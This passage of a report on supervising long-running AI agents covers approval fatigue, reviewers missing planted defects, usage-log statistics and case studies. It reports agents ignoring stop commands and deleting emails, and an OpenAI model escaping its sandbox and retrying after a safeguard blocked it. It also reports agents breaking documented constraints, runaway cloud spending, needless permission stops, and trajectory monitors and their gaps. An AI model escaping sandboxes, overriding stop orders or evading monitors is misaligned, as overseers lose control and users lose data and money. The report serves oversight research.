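The engineer in the overnight example is unavailable for hours, so a four-minute limit would only postpone the alert that wakes them. But Horvitz and colleagues' email tool also let users set a different limit for each level of urgency. An agent could likewise hold its question about the unused module until 6 a.m. but send an alert immediately if it found it had damaged live data.

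### Approval by habit

Coding agents often interrupt people to ask for permission. By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask before it ran commands or changed files. When Anthropic introduced auto mode as an alternative in 2026, it reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the risk of "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Auto mode lets routine actions through and sends the rest to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them.

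A high acceptance rate can come from careful reviewers as well as careless ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve the other 990, or 99%, while someone who never read the prompts would approve all 1,000. The rates are almost the same, but only the perfect reviewer stops the dangerous actions. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know which requests were dangerous.

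Anthropic later ran a test of this kind, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work in a coding environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

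This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 93% figure. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer with a real database. Anthropic also ran the study while deciding whether to make auto mode the default. In an earlier test, auto mode's own classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted.

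By August, users accepted 97% of permission prompts, but they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code submitted for approval. People may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Without planted errors in the plans, the rejection rate can't show how many bad plans people catch.

People sometimes approve requests without enough information to judge them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them, including 80 that involved automatic approval and 31 that involved uninformative prompts. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the script will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing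 trust. A harness therefore shouldn't treat a long series of approvals as permission to stop asking.

Asking people less often doesn't necessarily make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Ting Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, a second had a model review them, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, such as spending money.

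The standing rules cut prompts from 18 to about 11 per person, but this group's block rate for unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than with separate approval. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Users had personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. The three designs differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fewer prompts. It does suggest that the engineer should use a "never" rule for any limit they really want.

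Habitual approval may also change what the agent does. *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on long tasks that they could complete only by breaking a documented constraint. Making the agents more persistent raised the violation rate across four models from 29.2% to 58.3%. The rate stayed high when the user was silent, agreed with the agent, or expressed trust in it. It returned to roughly the original level only when the user asked for the basis of each action before allowing the next. An overseer who is asleep can't ask these questions, so the harness has to enforce the most important constraints.

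### Errors in finished work

A progress report, unlike a permission prompt, requires the overseer to judge whether completed work is right. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested this judgment with 36 people, who each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests did not detect. The researchers had told participants that these tests covered only basic functions.

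Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 hidden defects with usable results. They failed to fix the other 43, but in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. The table shows how far they got in their checking.

| Stage reached | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
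| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. The largest loss came from checks that were too general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. The supplied example still gave the right answer, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed the mistake, because the balance should have been zero.

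In the interval formula, q is the chance that a check catches a fault. This experiment suggests that q is about 0.4 for subtle defects, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so no single value will fit every codebase. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%. More experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of defects fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of the increase. Participants checked about as often as before, but their checks were more relevant and they interpreted the results better.

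A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in tasks that came immediately after one in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. Dissanayake and colleagues call this result suggestive, because only six people contributed to the second figure.

### Plans, summaries and lists of assumptions

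Presenting the agent's work better might help people find errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lists its plan, actions and summaries. Each study had 12 participants.

In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. The most common cause was that the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. This happened six times, but only three of the people affected noticed, and none of them worked out the right answer. People found the full record long and repetitive, especially when they returned to it after doing something else.

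The second study compared three shorter formats: a flowchart of the agent's main steps, a written summary with statements linked to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the checklist. Each format was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, so people can miss a mistake in execution when the plan looks plausible.

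In the third study, the researchers compared the full record alone with the full record plus the checklist and links to the evidence.

| | Full record | Record with checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The checklist helped people find errors faster but barely changed their accuracy, and it made them more confident in their mistakes. The researchers suspect that its green check marks contributed to this overconfidence, because they appeared whenever the agent's record listed a requirement as met, even if the record was wrong.

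These comparisons changed the structure of the information as well as its length, so they don't show how long a report should be. All of them also took place after the agent had finished. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and need to supervise agents while they work.

People seem to like having checks during a task. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with checks between steps, 39 of 48 participants preferred this to a single check at the end. Users of *Morae* (2025), an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make, rated their awareness of its actions at 6.2 on average, compared with 4.9 for OpenAI's Operator. But Dissanayake and colleagues' participants felt confident even when they had missed a defect, so these ratings are weak evidence that people catch more errors.

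None of these experiments varied the clock time between reports. Zhou and colleagues came closest, but they scheduled reports by the agent's steps. No one appears to have tested whether an overseer catches more with a report every hour than with one every four hours.

### A report for the overnight run

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and identified four ways they oversee agents: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result. The engineer with the migration will be asleep for most of the run, so they can't rely on watching the agent work.

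The best time to question the plan is 10 p.m., before the work starts. If the engineer can stay up until 10:30, a first report then will be more useful than those at midnight, 2 a.m. and 4 a.m., which nobody will read when they arrive. The later reports are still worth saving because they can help the engineer work out when a mistake began. If a serious alarm has already paused the run, a half-asleep engineer can leave it paused until morning instead of having to decide quickly.

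The morning report should make specific checks easy. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) points out that agents make consequential choices without telling the user, including assumptions about incomplete requirements and departures from instructions. The report could list these first, along with what the tests leave out:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Assumption | The old billing code stores amounts in cents. |
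| Departure from instructions | The agent changed a shared configuration file outside the agreed folder. |
| Gap in the tests | No test combines a charge with a refund. |
| Check for the engineer to run | Enter a $50 charge and a $50 refund. The balance should be zero. |

No experiment has tested this exact format, and the results for Magentic-UI suggest that a tidy list could create false confidence. The harness should therefore fill in test results and file changes from its own records. The report should link to the evidence and leave an item unmarked if only the agent has checked it.

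The engineer could also practice on planted errors. A colleague might occasionally add a known defect to a copy of the agent's work, then tell the engineer whether they had caught it. The vigilance research and Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, in which performance improved after feedback, both suggest this could help, though neither tested it on long runs.

The report also has to fit the time the reader has. Participants who fixed a hidden defect took an average of 10.8 minutes per task, including the time to get the code written and corrected, and each task involved only one short function. At that pace, reviewing 400 migrated files would take 72 hours. An engineer with one hour before work could review about five, so the report should list the riskiest files first.

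## What usage data show about how long agents run and when they stop

Usage logs can show how long agents run on people's own projects and what makes them stop, whereas in oversight experiments researchers choose the tasks and sometimes plant the errors. The most detailed study of usage logs, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), covers late 2025 and early 2026. Other groups have since published data that support some of its findings and conflict with others.

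### Claude Code and the public API

One of Anthropic's two sources was Claude Code, its own coding agent, where it can follow a session from start to finish. It measured *turns*, which begin when Claude starts working and end when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The overnight migration would be a single turn if the agent never stopped to ask anything.

Thousands of customers run Claude in their own harnesses through the public API. Anthropic can't reliably link a customer's separate requests into sessions, so it sampled 998,481 individual tool calls and had Claude classify each one from its context. This sample covers many more kinds of agent than Claude Code does, but it can't show how long any of them ran.

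About 80% of the API calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified calls as having human involvement when they had none. 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, so a run of 2,000 tool calls would include about 16 at that rate.

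One group of calls came from agents that monitored computer systems during "heartbeat checks". These agents scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. People already use agents that presumably wake on a timer, but the calls don't show whether anyone reads the results.

### How long turns last

The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. But the 99.9th percentile of turn length, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

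It has declined somewhat since mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a doubling of the user base by mid-February changed the mix of sessions, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to narrower tasks at work. If so, holiday projects may also explain part of the earlier rise. Turn length also depends on the model's speed. Anthropic's Fast Mode for Claude Opus 4.6 produces text 2.5 times as fast, so a turn can be much shorter for the same work.

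Two later datasets also measure turns in Claude Code. *AI Agent Autonomy* (Jellyfish Research) uses records from business customers of the software analytics company Jellyfish. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to make public, and it covers several coding agents.

| Source | Period | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
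|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2025 to February 2026 | About 45 seconds | Under 25 minutes, rising to over 45 |
| Jellyfish Research | Spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues | January to September 2026 | About 20 seconds | 55 minutes |

In all three sources, most turns are very short. Jellyfish counts in whole minutes, so its median of one minute is also the lowest value it can record. The longest turns are harder to compare because Jellyfish's 94-minute figure comes from a different group of users and includes idle time. It therefore doesn't show that turns doubled in length after January. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the length of the longest turns fluctuated over the eight months, while the median stayed fairly stable.

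An agent may also do little work during a long turn. In a small sample of its longest runs, Jellyfish found one agent that ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. Another ran a check every ten minutes without producing anything.

Anthropic sees a "deployment overhang" in its data, meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It argues that if turn length depended only on capability, it would jump with each new model, but the rise was smooth. Jellyfish did see a jump after Opus 4.7 came out, when the 99.9th percentile turn length for that model rose above 150 minutes before settling near 90, within its predecessor's range.

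Anthropic also compares its turn lengths with METR's time horizon, though it acknowledges that the two are not directly comparable. Short turns are weak evidence of unused autonomy because many requests are too small to need an hour of an agent's work. In Baumann and colleagues' data, the most common specific request was to explain existing code (18%), and another 13% of requests were for version control, such as saving changes.

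### Total running time in Codex

Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, used OpenAI's data to add up the time that each user's Codex agents were active in a day. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had 2.5 hours of agent work. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, which is possible only because they ran several agents at once. That figure had grown by nearly 88% since April 7. Among users outside OpenAI, the 99th percentile was much lower but also grew, by about 25% for organizational accounts and 50% for individual ones.

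This growth could come from longer turns, more turns or more agents in parallel, and the daily totals don't separate them. Almost 29% of users at OpenAI had five or more agents working at once at some point in a week, while about two thirds of outside users never had more than one.

The totals also depend on how the researchers count waiting time. Johnston and colleagues included gaps of up to 30 minutes between an agent's responses and removed longer ones, which they attribute mostly to agents that had paused or were waiting for a person. This rule would count the migration's 20-minute builds as running time but exclude a 40-minute build during which the agent sent no response.

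People are also giving agents larger tasks. In December 2025, 2.1% of individual Codex users made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more. In May 2026, 25.6% did. A model estimated those task lengths, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

These figures provide little evidence about agents left unattended overnight. An eight-hour turn would be more than ten times as long as Anthropic's 99.9th percentile. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI also exclude agents started by a script with no user present. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a follow-up on about 400,000 interactive sessions, calls such use a substantial share of activity and measuring it a priority for later work.

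### Whether experienced users monitor more

At the time of the February study, Claude Code still asked for approval by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in strategy. New users check each action in advance, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that regulators should ask whether people can monitor agents and intervene effectively, instead of requiring human approval of every action.

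That reading is plausible, but the numbers have other possible explanations. One is that longer turns give users more time to interrupt. If the chance of an interruption per minute stayed constant, turns about 1.8 times as long would raise the rate from 5% to 9%. Experienced users may well have longer turns. In Anthropic's follow-up, each prompt from an expert in the task led to 12 actions on average, compared with 5 for a novice. This is only indirect support, because knowing the task is different from having used Claude Code often. Measuring interruptions per minute of running time would help distinguish greater vigilance from the effect of longer turns.

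Selection may also explain the pattern. The comparison includes only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from others from the start, and people who disliked supervising an agent may have quit. Following the same people over time would show how much individuals change.

Anthropic also suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input, and that some of the move to auto-approval may just be people adjusting a default they never wanted. Interruptions may also replace refusals, because a user on auto-approval isn't asked about each action and has to interrupt to stop a bad one. Users later accepted 93% of permission prompts, so the other 7% would have to be counted along with interruptions to see whether people were correcting the agent more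 often.

Interventions by Anthropic's own staff instead fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic interprets this drop as a sign of growing autonomy and the customers' higher rate as a sign of active monitoring. These interpretations can both be true, since the staff figure is per session and the customer figure is per turn, but a count of interventions alone doesn't show which interpretation is right.

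Anthropic also has a commercial interest in concluding that agents can safely work with fewer approvals. This matters more for Claude's judgments about complexity, human involvement and reasons for stopping than for turn lengths and interruptions, which come straight from the logs.

Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns but pushed back after about 46% of them, by correcting the result, rejecting it or reporting a failure. A model labeled the pushback and matched human judgment on 79% of a test set. Even with that error rate, most correction seems to happen after the agent has stopped, which on an overnight run would be the next morning.

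### Reasons for stopping

Anthropic had Claude examine 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions and group the reasons for each.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical context | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostic information | 21% | The work was too slow, stuck or overdone | 17% |
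| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Elapsed time is not among the listed reasons Claude stopped on its own. The list covers 92% of those stops, so a few of the rest could be time-based, but time-triggered check-ins were at most a rare part of how Claude Code worked with people. This isn't surprising, because the median turn lasts 45 seconds and most users presumably set no time limit.

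Users sometimes interrupted agents for taking too long. If 17% of interruptions concerned work that was slow, hanging or excessive, and people interrupted 5% to 9% of turns, then such interruptions ended roughly 1% of all turns. The share that was about time is smaller, because the category also includes agents that did too much. In the cases about time, the user acted as a watchdog timer, which the harness has to provide when an agent runs overnight.

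The two studies differ on whether Claude or the user stops the work more often. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. Baumann and colleagues found the reverse, with Claude asking in only about 3% of turns, which they noted was far below Anthropic's figure. Definitions probably explain part of the gap. Baumann and colleagues appear to count uses of a dedicated question tool, while Anthropic's classifier could also detect a question at the end of an ordinary message. The users also differ, and about 16% of the *SWE-chat* sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool.

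Many interruptions come just as the agent moves from planning to doing. In *SWE-chat*, the tool that Claude Code uses to finish a plan accounts for 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. People seem to use that moment to redirect the agent before it changes any code, which fits Claude Code users' high rate of plan rejection.

### Pauses in AI Village

Agents also stop to wait. In AI Village, the public experiment with groups of agents, an agent can choose to pause. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* examined 6,070 of these pauses. Agents reported how long their work had taken almost perfectly when they could see timestamps, but for the pauses, the typical error in their estimates more than doubled.

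An agent that plans to ask a question, wait half an hour and then decide may misjudge the wait. It may then act before the engineer has had a fair chance to answer, or stay idle long after it should have moved on. The harness can prevent both by waking the agent at a set time and telling it how long it has waited.

A second agent is a poor check on the first one's estimate. After an agent in AI Village saw another's figure, its own guess was within 2 minutes of that figure, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. In one episode, an agent claimed "80+ minutes" of work when 74 minutes had passed. Another agent confirmed the claim within 25 seconds, and a third then repeated it.

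### Complaints about needless stops

In spring 2026, many Claude Code users complained that the agent had become worse, and some complaints were about stopping. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a widely shared GitHub post by a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. The technology site KOCPC reports that the director's team wrote a script to detect telltale phrases in Claude's messages. The script found none before March 8. Over about the next two weeks, it found 40 cases of asking permission to continue, 18 of stopping early at a "good stopping point", and 73 of blaming a problem on something else.

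These counts are better evidence than an anecdote, but the script matched phrases and couldn't identify which questions were needless. The 73 cases of blame aren't necessarily stops. The counts also come from one team, with no total number of turns for comparison. The zero before March 8 is informative only if the team also ran the script on sessions from before that date.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the wider complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products, but not the API, and said that Anthropic had resolved all three by April 20. If any of those changes also made the agent stop more often, stop rates can shift within weeks for reasons unrelated to the tasks, and the February percentages may not describe later versions.

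Researchers who want long runs have built workarounds to keep agents working. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent ran for tens of hours. The agent often ended its turn and waited for a message, and each time the harness replied, "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." After a few hours the agent also tended to fall into idle loops, so the harness restarted its session every hour, with a five-minute warning to save its notes.

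An automatic reply of this kind suits an open-ended experiment but would be risky for the migration. In Anthropic's data, 12% of stops are requests for credentials or access, which an instruction to continue can't supply. Another 11% are requests for approval, and the agent might take that instruction as a yes. A safer harness would send the automatic reply only when the agent has asked nothing, and would pass any questions to the engineer.

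### Whether a stop came at the right moment

Usage logs show when an agent stopped, but not whether it should have. Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and took this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But complex tasks also contain more points at which an agent could ask, so even an agent that asked at random would ask more often on them. Anthropic also warned that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect when it stops.

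Cases where an agent should have stopped but didn't are even harder to find. In 32% of the interruptions, a person stepped in to supply missing context. The agent perhaps should have asked for it, but may have had no way of knowing that anything was missing. If nobody notices the gap, the turn appears in the log as normal and completed.

Ordinary usage data also can't show whether an agent quit too early, because they contain no score for the work. In the tests described in *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, GPT-5.6 Sol typically stopped after about thirty minutes of rebuilding a program, almost regardless of how hard the program was, and scored 82%. Claude Opus 5 ran for a median of 93 minutes and scored almost 97%. The models and harnesses both differed, so the extra time may not explain the whole gap. Without the scores, the run times would not have shown that Sol often stopped with work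 left to do.

Someone therefore has to judge individual stops. Anthropic's privacy rules keep its researchers from reading the sessions, but the *SWE-chat* transcripts are public, so researchers could use them to check how often a user's answer differed from what the agent would have done without it. They would still miss some of the worst cases. A session enters that dataset only if the developer saves code from it, and people who abandon a failed run often save nothing.

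The engineer can keep a similar record for the migration. Each question in the morning list could include the choice the agent would have made on its own. If the engineer nearly always agrees with that choice for one type of question, such as where to put a renamed file, the agent can stop asking about it. The agent should keep asking about types where the engineer often disagrees, even though it has to wait for an answer.

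## Reports from individual long runs

A person who ran an agent can describe what usage logs leave out, such as what the agent was trying to do, who noticed a problem, and how long that took. In the runs described here, mistakes took from minutes to months to be discovered, and that delay largely determines whether a scheduled report could have helped.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent running on a Mac mini to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it not to act until she said so, but it started deleting emails anyway.

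Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts and a screenshot of the conversation. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. At 6:01 she told it not to do that, at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she told it again in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands to delete more emails. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini. It stopped only when she killed every process on the machine, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

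Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that Yue lost her entire inbox, but the agent's own message to her mentioned hundreds of emails.

Yue blamed *compaction*, in which many harnesses replace older text with a summary when a conversation nears the limit of the context window. She concluded that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction and that the summary left out her instruction to wait. The same workflow had run well for weeks on a small test inbox. If her explanation is right, she could have learned little from the test about how the workflow would handle the real inbox, because the test never filled the context window.

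The cause is uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying that she had deleted all the "be proactive" instructions she could find beforehand, but might have missed one. The agent also told her afterward that it remembered her instruction and had violated it, but this is only weak evidence against her explanation because she had just repeated the instruction in her question.

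A scheduled report would not have helped, because Yue was already watching and objected within minutes. OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeat would have come too late, and the harness skips it while the agent is busy. The problem was that her "stop" reached the agent as a chat message. The harness may have delivered it late, or the model may have ignored it; it is unclear from the published accounts which happened. A stop button that cuts off the model's calls, like the central halt OpenAI later built, works in either case.

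The email tool should also have enforced the approval rule. If it had been read-only until Yue unlocked deletion, losing the instruction would have done no harm. For the overnight migration, the engineer should likewise use permissions to enforce "use the test copy of the database only". Softer instructions, such as leaving unused modules alone, can go in a file that the harness adds back after every compaction. A rehearsal should be long enough to trigger at least one compaction.

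### OpenAI's model for very long tasks

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry two months earlier. While monitoring this use, OpenAI saw unwanted behavior that its tests before deployment had not revealed.

Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the model followed the public benchmark's instructions for participants to post on GitHub. After about an hour, it got outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record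 submissions cited it.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and kept trying after a safeguard blocked it. It described this openly in its comments to the user, so a person reading them in time could have stopped it.

OpenAI responded by pausing internal access to the model. A report every two hours could easily have arrived after the result was posted publicly. An alert at the first blocked attempt would have given someone most of an hour to step in.

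OpenAI also found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs. After OpenAI trained the new model to retain them, it followed its instructions for longer. OpenAI published no figures, so it is unclear how quickly retention declines, or whether the decline depends on steps or tokens. OpenAI also didn't say whether the instructions had dropped out of the model's context, as Yue believed hers had, or were still there but had less influence.

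Either way, the harness could restate the migration's limits in the messages that request reports at midnight, 2 a.m. and 4 a.m. But elapsed time is a crude trigger for these reminders, because an agent that waits two hours for a build reads almost nothing new. Reminders after each compaction, or after a set number of tokens, would work better.

### Monitoring a whole run

Many safeguards judge one action at a time. METR's *Notes* include a September 2026 evaluation of one such monitor, which can block individual actions. OpenAI concluded that such checks are not enough for long runs, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved.

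The migration agent might copy real customer records into the test database to reproduce a bug, then attach that database to a bug report on a public website an hour later. A monitor that saw only the second action would miss that the test data included real customer records.

OpenAI therefore built a monitor that reviews the *trajectory* (the whole run so far) for signs that the model is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. If the monitor finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the run and can resume it after a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see when the monitor had intervened.

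This kind of monitor needs its own schedule. If a run has 2,000 steps and each adds 500 tokens, the full record is a million tokens long. A monitor that reread everything after each step would read about a billion tokens in total. Rereading every 100 steps would reduce that to about 10.5 million, but a harmful sequence could continue for up to 99 steps before the next review. Summaries and stored computations would reduce the computation needed, though a summary can omit an important step. OpenAI has not published how often its monitor runs.

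To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to kill. The command timed out before taking effect, so the low rating may be partly due to luck. The replays were also inexact, since the model didn't always attempt the same action.

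OpenAI then restored limited access. Over the several weeks to July 20, it saw no serious circumvention of the safeguards. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less often.

### Runaway spending

In May 2026 an agent tried to map DN42, a network that hobbyists use to practice running internet infrastructure. Lan Tian, a member of the network, describes the episode in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (2026). The operator had given the agent access to a paid Amazon cloud account and set a deadline for the following week.

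According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent rented five large servers with 48 processors each, along with other services. It then repeatedly reapplied its setup file, creating duplicates of the whole system. About a day later, the operator noticed a $6,531.30 charge on their card and shut the agent down. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

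The operator had set a deadline but apparently no spending limit. The deadline did not contain the cost and may have encouraged the agent to pay for speed. Members of the network also contributed to the cost by deliberately misleading the agent and trying to waste its paid network traffic. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, notes that the story comes from Lan Tian's account and the operator's own messages, not from records that outsiders can check.

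If the charges built up at a steady rate, they came to about $270 an hour, so a report after two hours could have saved most of the money if it had contained the right information. InfoQ points out that Amazon's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and Amazon's budget alerts use the same delayed data. An agent that checked its bill every two hours might therefore have reported in good faith that it had spent almost nothing. Amazon's activity log records each server launch within minutes, so a report that listed the running servers would have exposed the problem. An alert on each launch of a large server would have exposed it sooner, and a rule against renting large servers would have prevented it.

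Some losses happen too fast for any check-in to prevent. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) gives the details. An agent at a financial company, which Mandiant did not name, was correcting errors in the company's accounts when it came across a corrupted entry. The tool for formatting the entry failed, and the agent kept trying to repair the entry, making more than 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour.

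Those calls cost about $3.30 each on average. The $200 limit from the overnight example, checked before every call, would have stopped the agent after about 60 calls, or roughly 15 seconds at that pace. The whole episode could have happened between two hourly reports. A limit on repeated failures would also have stopped the agent, because it was retrying the same broken record.

Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *This CEO was out at dinner when he caught his AI agent* that the chief executive of Maxio happened to notice over dinner that his agent was wasting tokens, which cost him $1,000 over one weekend. Amazon has lost far more on its projects, and its engineers are now building automatic spending caps, according to The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed*.

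### Two weeks on a compiler

The longest of these runs was largely a success. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes an experiment at the company in which sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, dates the report to February 5, 2026.

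The harness was a version of the Ralph loop and started a new session whenever one ended. Each agent claimed a task by writing a small file, so no two would choose the same task, and merged its finished work into a shared copy of the code. The loop had no stopping point and required no approvals, so Carlini ran it in isolated containers. One agent accidentally ended its own loop by killing the program that ran it.

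Nobody steered individual sessions, but Carlini kept looking for mistakes and changed the tests when he found them. He thus supervised the agents mainly through their surroundings. He writes that Claude "can't tell time" and, left alone, will spend hours running tests instead of making progress. He made two changes to the test harness to deal with this:

- It printed progress only occasionally, so that the output didn't fill the context window.
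- By default, it ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could tell when it had broken something, while different agents got different samples.

The second change makes a sense of time less necessary, because an agent that starts the tests without considering how long they take loses much less time. Carlini intended the agents' samples to together cover all the files. If the samples were independent, though, sixteen 10% samples would cover about 81% of the tests on average, and sixteen 1% samples about 15%. A full test run is therefore still worth scheduling from time to time.

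Other changes helped the agents work without memory of earlier sessions. The agents kept progress files up to date, and the harness wrote each error on a single, easily searched line. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic tests that kept such changes out of the shared code.

A scheduled check would have been most useful when the agents started compiling the Linux kernel. All of them hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. A daily count of solved problems would have shown that they were stuck. At the project's average cost, each day like this wasted up to about $1,400. Carlini fixed the problem by having GCC, an established compiler, build a random majority of the kernel's files, so that each agent worked on different failures.

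The finished compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could build Linux for three types of processor, but it still relied on GCC for one step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs. The code it produced ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off. By the end, fixes and new features frequently broke existing features, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of Opus 4.6. More time alone would probably not have helped much. He also found the results unsettling, because people who see the tests pass may assume the job is done.

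### Two games that looked finished

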